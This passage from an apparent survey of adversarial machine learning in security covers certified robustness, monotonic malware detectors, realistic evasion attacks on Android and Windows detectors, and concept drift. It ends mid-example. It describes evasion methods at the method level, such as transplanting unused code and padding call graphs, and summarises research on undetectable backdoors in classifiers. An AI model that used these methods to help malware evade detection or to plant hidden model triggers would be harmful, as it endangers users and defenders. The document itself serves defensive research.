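| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
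| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by about eight points at radius 1 on ImageNet, but it is still well behind the 2019 smoothing result, and smoothing has improved since then. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a smoothed ImageNet classifier with 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It made certification nearly ten times faster and raised certified accuracy above that of standard smoothing.

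These figures are not comparable with the 73.71% that the best CIFAR-10 model scores under attack at 8/255, because the proofs cover much smaller changes. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about four times the largest LipNeXt radius in the table, 0.42. Spread evenly, a change of 0.42 is about 2/255 per value. Even for these smaller changes, the proofs hold for fewer images.

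### Certificates for malware files

Gaussian noise makes no sense for programs because their bytes are symbols, and adding 0.3 to a symbol has no meaning. Inserting a single byte also shifts everything after it. Huang, Marchant and colleagues instead measure edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. Their method, RS-Del, makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes at random from each, classifies what remains of each copy with a malware detector, and combines the results by vote.

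Random deletion helps because an altered byte can change a vote only if it survives. Suppose the method deletes each byte with probability 99.5% and an attacker substitutes r bytes. All the altered bytes disappear from a copy with probability 0.995^r, leaving an input that the original file could also have produced. The share of votes for "malicious" can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.995^r. If the original vote was unanimous, at least 50.3% of votes are still for "malicious" after 137 substitutions. If 90% of the original votes were for "malicious", the certificate covers up to 101 substitutions. The same formula covers any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions.

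The table shows results for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Radius as a share of the file (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |

At 99.5% deletion, the detector had a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, but it made about three times as many mistakes on unaltered files as the ordinary detector. Accuracy fell further on a second collection, VTFeed, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a median certified radius of 68 bytes. A defender can move the voting threshold to favour robustness on malicious files. On Sleipnir2, this raised their median radius to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

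Huang, Marchant and colleagues defend the 128-byte budget by pointing to hand-written detection rules. In their tests of one commercial rule set, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could evade most of those rules by changing fewer bytes than the budget allows. A 128-byte certificate covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ possible variants of a 10-kilobyte file.

Even so, this is a very small neighbourhood for malware. The victim never looks at the program's bytes, so the attacker can compress the file, add a megabyte of unused data or rewrite the whole program, as long as it still works. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) therefore reject small-change budgets for malware altogether in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. In the RS-Del tests, four of six published attacks produced files well outside the certified distance. The smoothed detector still resisted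 four of the six better than the alternatives did, but that result comes from testing and doesn't follow from the certificate.

Other methods smooth over larger pieces. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits a file into consecutive chunks, classifies each one separately and counts the votes, much as voting defences against poisoning split up the training data. Suppose the classifier labels 70 chunks "malicious" and 30 "harmless". An attacker who overwrites a region touching 19 chunks can turn at most 19 votes, even by changing every byte in the region, which leaves a majority of 51 to 49 for "malicious". But the guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within a limit on the number of chunks affected, and a real attacker has no reason to do so. An attacker who can append 41 harmless-looking chunks without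 touching the rest changes the vote to 71 to 70 for "harmless".

For PDF files, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures distance on the tree of objects inside the document, which is closer to how attackers edit PDFs. It also notes that earlier attempts to retrain malware classifiers on adversarial examples had drastically increased false positives.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to network traffic. Measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to conservative bounds based on only 200 noisy samples. But the measured figure leaves out inputs that the detector had already misclassified, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The attacks were also built on a different model, so the gap may be partly due to a weak test.

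### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Malware authors can make some changes much more easily in one direction than in the other. For example, they can import a library function that the program never uses, but removing one that it needs may break it. A monotonic classifier uses this asymmetry by ensuring that raising a feature's value never lowers the malware score. If an attacker can only raise feature values, adding content will not help them evade detection, and the proof of this needs no limit on the size of the change.

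Incer, Theodorides and colleagues examined 13 categories of features in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) and kept eight. They dropped features such as network addresses, which an attacker can easily change. They reversed others. For example, the digital signature feature became "not signed by Microsoft", because an attacker can easily remove a signature but can't easily obtain one from Microsoft. They also replaced the separate features for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, with one feature for using any packer, because an attacker could lower the feature for one packer by switching to another.

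Over five test periods, the monotonic detector caught an average of 61.9% of malware, with an average false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points in detection the cost of security.

A defender can avoid much of this loss by running both detectors and flagging any file that either one flags. Incer and colleagues caught 73% of malware this way, with thresholds adjusted to keep false positives near 1%. The monotonic detector caught 56%, and an attacker could not undo those detections using only the changes the researchers considered easy. The ordinary detector caught another 17%, but an attacker might still disguise those files.

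Microsoft added monotonic models to the antivirus component of Defender in late 2018. It reports that they catch less malware overall, but that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. Microsoft's models ignore digital certificates that make a file look trustworthy, because criminals have impersonated registered businesses to obtain them. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by checking a list of trusted signers by hand, but their guarantee still depends on attackers never obtaining a signature from one of those signers.

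The choice of features matters as much as the choice of model. Gimenez and colleagues tested a monotonic neural network on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs. Attacks failed against only 71.5% of the files it had detected, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. A monotonic model gives no protection when an attacker can lower its feature values. Some EMBER features record the proportion of each byte value in a file, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes.

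No attack got past the monotonic network when it used 40 features chosen to be hard to reduce. But its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one, was only 69.0%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 94.6% on the same features and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of files. The random forest may be the better practical choice, but only the monotonic network's result comes with a proof. The tests used eight attacks from one software package, each limited to 60 seconds.

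Gimenez and colleagues also considered an attacker who replaces one Windows function with a near-equivalent. This lowers the count of calls to the first function and raises the count for the second. If the detector instead counts calls to both functions together, the swap has no effect. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so its protection is proven only if the examples include everything the attacker can do.

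The latest monotonic detector loses less accuracy. Suppose a suspicious permission in an Android app scores 5 and each harmless-looking feature scores −1. If a detector adds the scores, an attacker can bring the total below zero by adding six harmless-looking features. A detector that takes the highest score stays at 5 however many the attacker adds. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses this idea in MalSets, which takes the maximum of each of 200 signals and combines the maxima with non-negative weights. A text encoder lets MalSets use features that did not appear in its training data.

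Five attacks that add content all failed against MalSets. Without the restriction on the weights, the strongest attack fooled the same design 96.5% of the time. The restriction reduced F1 from 48.1% to 38.4%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. Monotonic gradient-boosted trees had an F1 of 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for the ordinary version. Herzog and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker removes suspicious features without breaking the malware.

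Monotonicity can also apply to a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models whose malware score can't fall as new lines appear in a log of the program's actions, so harmless-looking activity can't cancel out earlier evidence.

### Properties that hold for every input

The certificates for images and byte sequences are local because each one covers changes to a particular input. A high certified accuracy on old test files is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle next year's malware. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) instead proves properties that hold for every possible input.

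Monotonicity is one such property. Another, stability, limits how much the score can change when an attacker changes one feature to any other value. A third prevents attackers from reversing high-confidence classifications by changing only features that cost almost nothing to change. For instance, an account classified as malicious with at least 98% confidence can't be reclassified as harmless through such changes.

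Training alternates between learning and checking. In one example, a detector looks for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and its suspicion score should rise as a site runs more background processes. A verifier searches for violations of this rule and finds that the score falls when the number of processes rises from one to three. The training program adds a constraint that forbids this, adjusts the detector and runs the verifier again. Training stops when the verifier proves that no violation remains.

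Chen, Liao and colleagues trained a detector of spam accounts on Twitter to satisfy five properties at once. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower than an unrestricted model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

Global properties remain true when the data change, but they don't guarantee correct verdicts. A detector that flags every account satisfies all three of the properties described above. A detector with these properties may also miss new spam that has none of the features it uses to identify spam. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

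### Which limits are fundamental

Some theorems rule out robustness itself for certain kinds of data. Suppose the 150,528 values of an input independently follow a standard normal distribution, and a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. Then at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.001) + r) of inputs lie within distance r of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For r = 5, that is 97%. A typical input has length 388, so a change of little more than 1% of that length is usually enough to reach an error, wherever the errors lie. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for points on high-dimensional spheres.

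No training method can get around this, but it applies only to data spread out that way. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. People still recognise them after small changes, so a robust way of classifying most photographs must exist.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a corresponding limit on the smoothing method in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. For broad families of noise, the largest change to every pixel that smoothing can certify is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of input values. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian vote shares alone cannot certify a larger ℓ2 radius than theirs. A method that uses more information about the network might do better. Higher resolution can also offset the per-pixel loss because it allows more noise. If an image becomes four times as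 wide and four times as high, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. Smoothing can then use four times as much noise and certify four times the ℓ2 radius, which cancels the loss.

Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes data with one robust feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and many fragile features that are almost always right when combined. A classifier must use the fragile features to exceed 95% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes, so no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on such data.

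Monotonic malware detectors face a version of this conflict when a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, because they can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when detectors used a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with every feature string. The limited feature list therefore caused the problem for most of these files.

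Gimenez and colleagues proved that any robust malware detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector with suitably processed features, so requiring monotonicity does not, in principle, rule out any robust detector. But the theorem doesn't help find those features, since the only processed feature could be the robust detector's own output.

Computational hardness is a different kind of limit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an exact method that is efficient in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. Designers can still build networks that are easy to certify, such as LipNeXt. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists and enough data is available, but a broad class of learning algorithms can't find it efficiently.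 Nobody has shown that spam or malware detection is such a task.

Cryptography also limits what an inspection can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If small details of an input contain a valid signature for the rest, the classifier changes its answer. The company can therefore get the result it wants by slightly altering almost any input. Without the key, a customer who can only send inputs has no practical way to distinguish this classifier from an honest one.

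A customer who can read the parameters might notice the check. However, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor for one training method that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, stays hidden even from someone who can see the parameters and the training data. These results mean that testing cannot establish the robustness of a model from an untrusted supplier, but they leave open the possibility of robust models and of certificates that hold by construction. The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the base classifier, so if customers add the noise and count the votes themselves, the certified radius holds even when the supplier has planted a backdoor.

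## Android malware and attacks that must produce a working program

Malware detectors usually work on numbers computed from a program. Even an attacker who knows exactly which numbers would get past the detector still has to build a program that has them and does its original job. Attacks on images don't need this step, because an image with changed pixels is still an image. Much of the research on building such programs concerns Android apps and a detector called DREBIN.

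### How DREBIN describes an app

DREBIN (Arp et al., 2014) examines an app without running it and collects eight groups of features. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares what it contains and needs. These cover the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, its components (such as screens and background services) and the system messages it responds to. The other four come from the code and cover calls to restricted functions, the permissions the code actually uses, calls to functions considered suspicious, and network addresses.

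Each feature is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or contains a particular web address. Every new address or component name in the training data adds another feature. *DEEPTRUST* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports 1,461,078 features in a training set of 75,000 apps. For any one app, nearly all the answers are no.

DREBIN is linear, like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. It adds up the weights of the features an app has and flags the app if the total is above a threshold. An attacker who could edit the list of features directly would only need to add some with strongly negative weights, which are typical of harmless apps. But in a real app, adding a feature means adding code or an entry in the manifest, and removing one may break the malware.

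### From features back to a program

In 2010, Nelson and colleagues asked about the step from a feature list back to a real object. Researchers now call this the inverse mapping problem. No formula turns a DREBIN feature list into an app, so an attacker can use a gradient to find which features to change, but not how to change the program.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set four conditions for a realistic attack:

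- Available transformations: the attacker uses only edits that they can make to the real object, such as adding code to an app.
- Preserved behaviour: the altered program still does what the original did.
- Plausibility: the result looks like a genuine program to someone who inspects it.
- Survival of preprocessing: the changes remain after any cleaning the defender does first, such as deleting code that can never run.

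Earlier attacks often failed at least one of these requirements. One Android attack broke most of the apps it altered. Another added permissions that the app never used, so a defender could find and remove them without machine learning.

Edits to a real app also change features that the attacker didn't mean to change. If x is the app's original features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the altered app has the features x + δ + η, where η is the unintended change.

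Suppose a detector flags any app that scores above 0, and a piece of malware scores 1.0. A screen copied from a weather app has a weight of −1.5, so adding it would lower the score to −0.5 if nothing else changed. But the screen's code needs the phone's location, which adds a permission (0.4) and a function call (0.6), and it contacts a weather server (−0.2). The score is therefore 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the detector still flags the app. If the malware had already been tracking the phone's location, its score of 1.0 would have included the permission and the call, and the same screen would have lowered it to −0.7. Because side effects differ from app to app, attackers generally can't work them all out in advance.

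Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an altered program can evade a detector only if some allowed change to the program's feature list would also evade it. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every allowed change exactly, as with pixels, but this is rarely true of software. The first result is useful to defenders because if no feature change that real edits could cause evades the detector, no altered program will either. However, the set of changes that real edits could cause is hard to describe.

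### Evading DREBIN with real apps

To test a realistic attack, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malware. Their program copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The copied code changed the features that the DREBIN detector extracts, but it never ran, so the malware behaved as before. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

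They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. For both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, every altered app that their tool managed to build evaded the targeted detector. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but one piece of copied code can add many features at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in their overall statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. Counting changed features had made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was. The hardening also lowered detection even without an attack. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%).

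The perfect success rate excludes apps on which the research tool crashed. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attacks on real apps are still largely impractical because transplanting whole modules adds many side-effect features and often stops the app from building. However, an attacker needs only one working version of a given app and can discard the failures.

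### The 2025 competition

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition for SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and disqualified any detector with a false positive rate above 1%.

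In the feature track, the attacker edited DREBIN's list directly and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 entries. The attacker knew the features, saw the detector's score for every attempt, and had unlimited attempts. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and varied the most successful sets of changes. It could add any feature but remove only some kinds.

The second track used real apps. The attacker did not know the model or its features. It chose from edits that a tool had already applied to the app without breaking it, such as adding a permission or renaming a component. The attacker could again make at most 100 changes.

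The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught, as Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report it.

| Detector | Unaltered malware | 25 features changed | 50 features | 100 features | Real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% (unofficial) |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
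| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust, built by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won the feature track. But an attacker who could change 25 of nearly 1.5 million entries got more than half of the malware past it, and with 100 changes it detected only one malicious app in five. C-PCT had the best official result on altered apps, although its designers built it not to resist attack but to stop updates from introducing errors on inputs a network had previously classified correctly.

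DeepTrust combines two neural networks that underwent different amounts of adversarial training on edited feature lists. The network with more adversarial training flags an app if it is very confident that the app is malicious. Otherwise, the other network can flag the app. If neither does, a model of harmless apps helps decide which network's prediction to use. An attacker therefore has to get past both networks, and the score they see may come from either one.

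Nelson asked how to build a set of learners that resists attack better than its members do. In one relevant experiment, a hardened network alone caught 31.4% of malware after 25 changes. Averaging its scores with an ordinary network's lowered detection to 21.3%, while using the two in sequence raised it to 40.1%. Some of that gain may have come from flagging more apps overall, since false positives rose from 1.1% to 1.7%. But the competition version also caught more malware after 100 changes than its strongest network did, 19.9% compared with 12.4%, and had fewer false positives.

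### Attacks and defences in 2026

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides which harmless code to add to malware and when to test the result. The program was trained on a surrogate model and then received only the target's verdict, not its score. With up to 20 queries per app, it evaded seven Android detectors 78.8% of the time on average. Choosing at random from the same pieces of code succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the attack's success comes from the available edits rather than from how the program chooses among them.

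McFadden and colleagues calculated each edit's effect on the features instead of building every altered app. Their success rates may therefore not reflect some of the build failures and unexpected side effects that Scano and colleagues describe.

They then used the attack for adversarial training, with an attacker who had full knowledge of the detectors. After 15 rounds of training on the altered malware, the attack succeeded 9.9% of the time. The older attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which the detectors had not trained on, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When the training examples came from the older attack instead, the new one still succeeded 62.4% of the time. The older attack always makes the edit that looks best at each step, so its examples covered fewer of the possible combinations of edits.

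Hardening lowered the average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. Its effectiveness also depended heavily on the defender knowing which edits to expect. In another experiment, the defender trained against half of the available pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one who could use all of them.

*PhantomCall* (2026) attacks Windows detectors by changing a program's call graph, the map of which functions call which others. It adds functions that run but have no lasting effect. The best version, which used the scores the detectors returned, evaded three very different detectors 85% to 100% of the time. To check that the malware still worked, the researchers ran samples in an isolated environment and compared their system calls with those of the originals. Between 86% and 97% behaved the same way, so up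 to one in seven of these evasions may have been useless to an attacker.

Brief adversarial training helped two of the Windows detectors only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 81.0% against MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and from 97.1% to 82.7% against MalGraph, which uses the structure of the code. It fell much further, from 85.0% to 26.3%, against the third detector, which relies entirely on the call graph.

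The researchers also tried simple rules that look for traces of the attack. One rule caught every altered program but flagged 9.5% of harmless ones. Another caught 99.9% of altered programs with 0.1% false positives, but a small change to the attack reduced its detection rate to 10.5%. Flagging a program whenever any rule matched caught every altered program, with 17.4% false positives.

### Does robustness carry over?

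Robustness against edited feature lists sometimes carries over to real altered programs, but a defender can't count on it. The most encouraging case is DeepTrust, whose networks trained only on edited lists. Altering real apps lowered its detection rate by less than one percentage point. But the attacker in that test knew little about the detector and did not use the code transplants of Pierazzi or McFadden, so DeepTrust might do much worse against such transplants.

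*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) also reports that training on invented data can help. The method creates points in a detector's internal representation that resemble malware but don't correspond to any real program. Fine-tuning on these points improved detection of new variants and of malware altered to evade detectors. The method is meant for new malware campaigns, when defenders have only a handful of samples and altering real programs may produce too few useful examples.

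Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), retraining Android detectors on edited feature lists did not make them highly robust to altered apps. Retraining on altered apps could protect against another attack that changed the same part of the app, but not against every kind of attack.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether using more unrealistic examples would make up for their lower quality. For Windows malware, raising the number from 1,500 to 6,000 left robustness to a real attack unchanged, and still lower than with 1,500 real altered programs. The two kinds of example had different features altered and occupied different regions of the detector's internal representation.

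A defence can protect against one kind of attack while making the other more successful. In *Q-MALDetect*, El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026) tested a Linux malware detector that treats a file's bytes as an image. They added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to smooth out small disturbances. The autoencoder reduced the success of attacks that changed the image's numbers directly, but raised the highest success rate of attacks on real files from 32.9% to 39.7%. It made the detector rely more on the program's code section, where the attacker could insert instructions. Adversarial training on both kinds of example lowered both success rates. The attacks used only 100 malicious files, so the exact figures are uncertain.

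*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that defenders should train only against the changes they want to resist, because careless adversarial training can make a detector more vulnerable to other changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) still consider the value of adversarial training for malware detectors underexplored. The theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. Training on edited feature lists should help when the edits cover the effects of real program changes on the features, but edits chosen at random or purely by gradient may miss most of those effects.

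Robustness to real altered programs does not guarantee robustness to edited feature lists either. C-PCT caught 35.8% of altered apps but only 0.2% of malware with 100 edited features, and DeepTrust caught 77.7% of the former and 19.9% of the latter. This gap matters less than the reverse, because an edited list is harmless if no working app can have it. But the set of possible edits is not fixed. The detectors that resisted half of McFadden's pieces of code had trained on realistic examples, and they failed against the rest because the defender guessed wrong about what attackers could do.

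Network traffic is easier to handle than Android apps in one respect, because researchers can often write the rules that protocols impose as formulas, while no short set of formulas describes every working Android app. For example, if a connection has 10 packets averaging 100 bytes, the total is 1,000 bytes. If an attacker adds 10 packets of 300 bytes, the packet count becomes 20, the total 4,000 and the average 200. A feature-space attack that changes only the average describes impossible traffic, which a program can reject by checking that the total equals the average times the count. The attacker also can't skip the exchange that opens a connection or fully control what the other computer sends back.

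### Features that are costly to change

A defender can use only features that attackers find hard to change, as Incer and colleagues did for their monotonic detectors, instead of trying to predict every edit. This makes detection somewhat worse. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because many easy-to-change features help distinguish malware from harmless programs when nobody is manipulating them.

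Gimenez and colleagues point out that an attacker can change almost any feature found by examining a program without running it, by adding useless sections or system calls. Some detectors also rely on accidental patterns in their training data. In one attack on PDF malware detectors, the presence of font objects, which anyone can add, turned out to be an important sign that a file was harmless.

A shorter feature list doesn't solve the problem by itself. McFadden and colleagues tested a set of only 379 features, covering function calls, permissions and system messages. When the attacker's surrogate closely matched the target, the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a DREBIN list of 10,000 features. The remaining features must also be hard to change, and a defender has to verify this for each one, usually by hand.

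Detectors could instead use features recorded while an app runs, which would defeat the transplants of Pierazzi and colleagues. But running every app takes much more time and computing power, and PhantomCall shows that attackers can also add code that runs without affecting the malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues suggested, but had not yet tested, another attack on monotonic detectors. An attacker could put a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app instead of adding harmless code to malware. A monotonic detector gives the combined app at least the score that the malicious piece would get alone, so the attack works only if that piece has too few suspicious features to trigger an alarm. This becomes easier as the defender keeps fewer features.

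## Malware detectors that are retrained as malware changes

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic tests had inflated many published scores for Android malware detectors, including some of their own. Reported F1 scores had reached 0.99 by then, which seemed to leave little to improve. The team retested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that analyzes how an app's functions call one another, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

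### Tests that use the future

Researchers often evaluate a detector by shuffling their apps, splitting them into ten parts, and testing on each part after training on the other nine. Shuffling mixes up the dates, so the detector may train on apps from 2016 and then be tested on one from 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so training on one later member of a family can help the detector recognize many earlier ones, an advantage that a deployed detector never has.

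The proportion of malware in a collection also affects a detector's score. A detector that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95 on a collection with 90% malware, but only 0.18 on one with 10%. Estimates of the proportion of Android apps that are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. MaMaDroid's best reported score came from a collection that was 86% malware.

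The table gives F1 scores from the retest. In each row, the training and test data contain the same share of malware.

| Dates | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In settings like those of the original papers, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.97. With realistic dates and proportions of malware, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Correcting the dates alone would have shown almost nothing about MaMaDroid, because when 90% of the samples are malware, even a detector that has stopped working can score about 0.95.

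Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, or the detector may only learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware. Under these conditions, a neural network using DREBIN's features did best of the three detectors, averaging 0.64 over the two years, although MaMaDroid had the highest published score.

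### New families and evasive files

*TESSERACT* measured the effect of concept drift over two years. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes drift caused by new malware families from drift caused by criminals changing the files of existing families, for example by compressing or encrypting them.

A newer data set suggests that new malware families are the harder problem, at least over a few weeks. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files that people first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A standard detector trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.48% of the malware from the next 12 weeks, at a false positive rate of 1%.

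They then tested similar detectors on two harder groups of malware, each mixed with the 303,000 harmless test files. One group held 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data. The other was a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first.

Joyce and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged across levels of sensitivity. It was 0.997 for the ordinary test malware, 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge set. The first figure isn't comparable with the others because half of the ordinary test files were malicious, so random guessing would have scored 0.5, compared with only about 0.01 and 0.02 in the other two tests. The new families therefore caused a real but moderate loss in performance, and the evasive files in the challenge set caused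 a much larger one.

Even these results may overstate how well the detectors perform. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it on a later scan, and harmless if none did, so malware that every product still missed would count as harmless. They discarded the files in between, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

### Late labels and limited analysts

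A company can retrain its detector on recent files, but it first has to find out which ones are malicious. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before the scan they used to judge whether a file was harmless. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the roughly 72,000 apps in their retraining experiment would take about 900 days, longer than the two years the apps cover.

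Retraining DREBIN every month on all of these apps raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the 1% of apps the detector was least certain about, 709 in total, raised it to 0.71, and labelling 5% raised it to 0.78. *Trident* (2026) describes this approach, called active learning, as the main remedy for drift, and also notes the cost of expert labels. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that retrained detectors may still perform inconsistently over time.

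A detector can also abstain and leave uncertain files to an analyst. DREBIN's F1 rose to 0.72 when it set aside 10,283 apps, about four months of review at 80 apps a day. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595 apps, and its F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Abstaining helps only if a detector's mistakes are among its less certain answers.

Newer tools therefore look for unfamiliar files separately. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies two of them, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses a neural network to place each file in a space where files of the same class lie close together. It counts a new file as unfamiliar if the file's distance from the centre of each class, harmless and malicious, is unusually large for that class.

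For each class, Transcendent calculates the share of the class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. Suppose the share is 60% for malware and 5% for harmless files. If the detector classifies the file as malware, Transcendent multiplies 0.60 by 1 − 0.05 and gets 0.57. For a file with shares of 3% and 2%, the result is 0.03 × 0.98, or about 0.03. The detector may still classify this second file as malware with high confidence, but the file resembles neither class, so an analyst should look at it.

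In Yang and colleagues' experiments, analysts usually inspect the 500 least familiar files, so an attacker has to get malware past the detector and keep it out of those 500. Some attacks that worked on the malware detector worked less well on the drift detector, because the malware detector can classify a file as harmless even if it doesn't look like a typical harmless file. Attackers can try to evade both detectors, however, and *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies evasion that keeps signs of drift small. Older drift alarms that monitor the error rate can't count an evasion as an error until someone discovers it.

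### Can an attacker mislead a detector and evade it at once?

Attackers can easily get files into the data that defenders collect. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker can mislead a detector and evade it at the same time, and this question applies to detectors that retrain on such files. Correct labels alone are not enough to prevent this kind of attack.

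Suppose a detector gives each file a suspicion score and blocks files above a threshold, which it sets halfway between the average harmless score and the average malicious score. Harmless files' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 6, so they average 3, and 1,000 known malicious files average 11. The threshold is therefore 7, and the detector blocks no harmless files.

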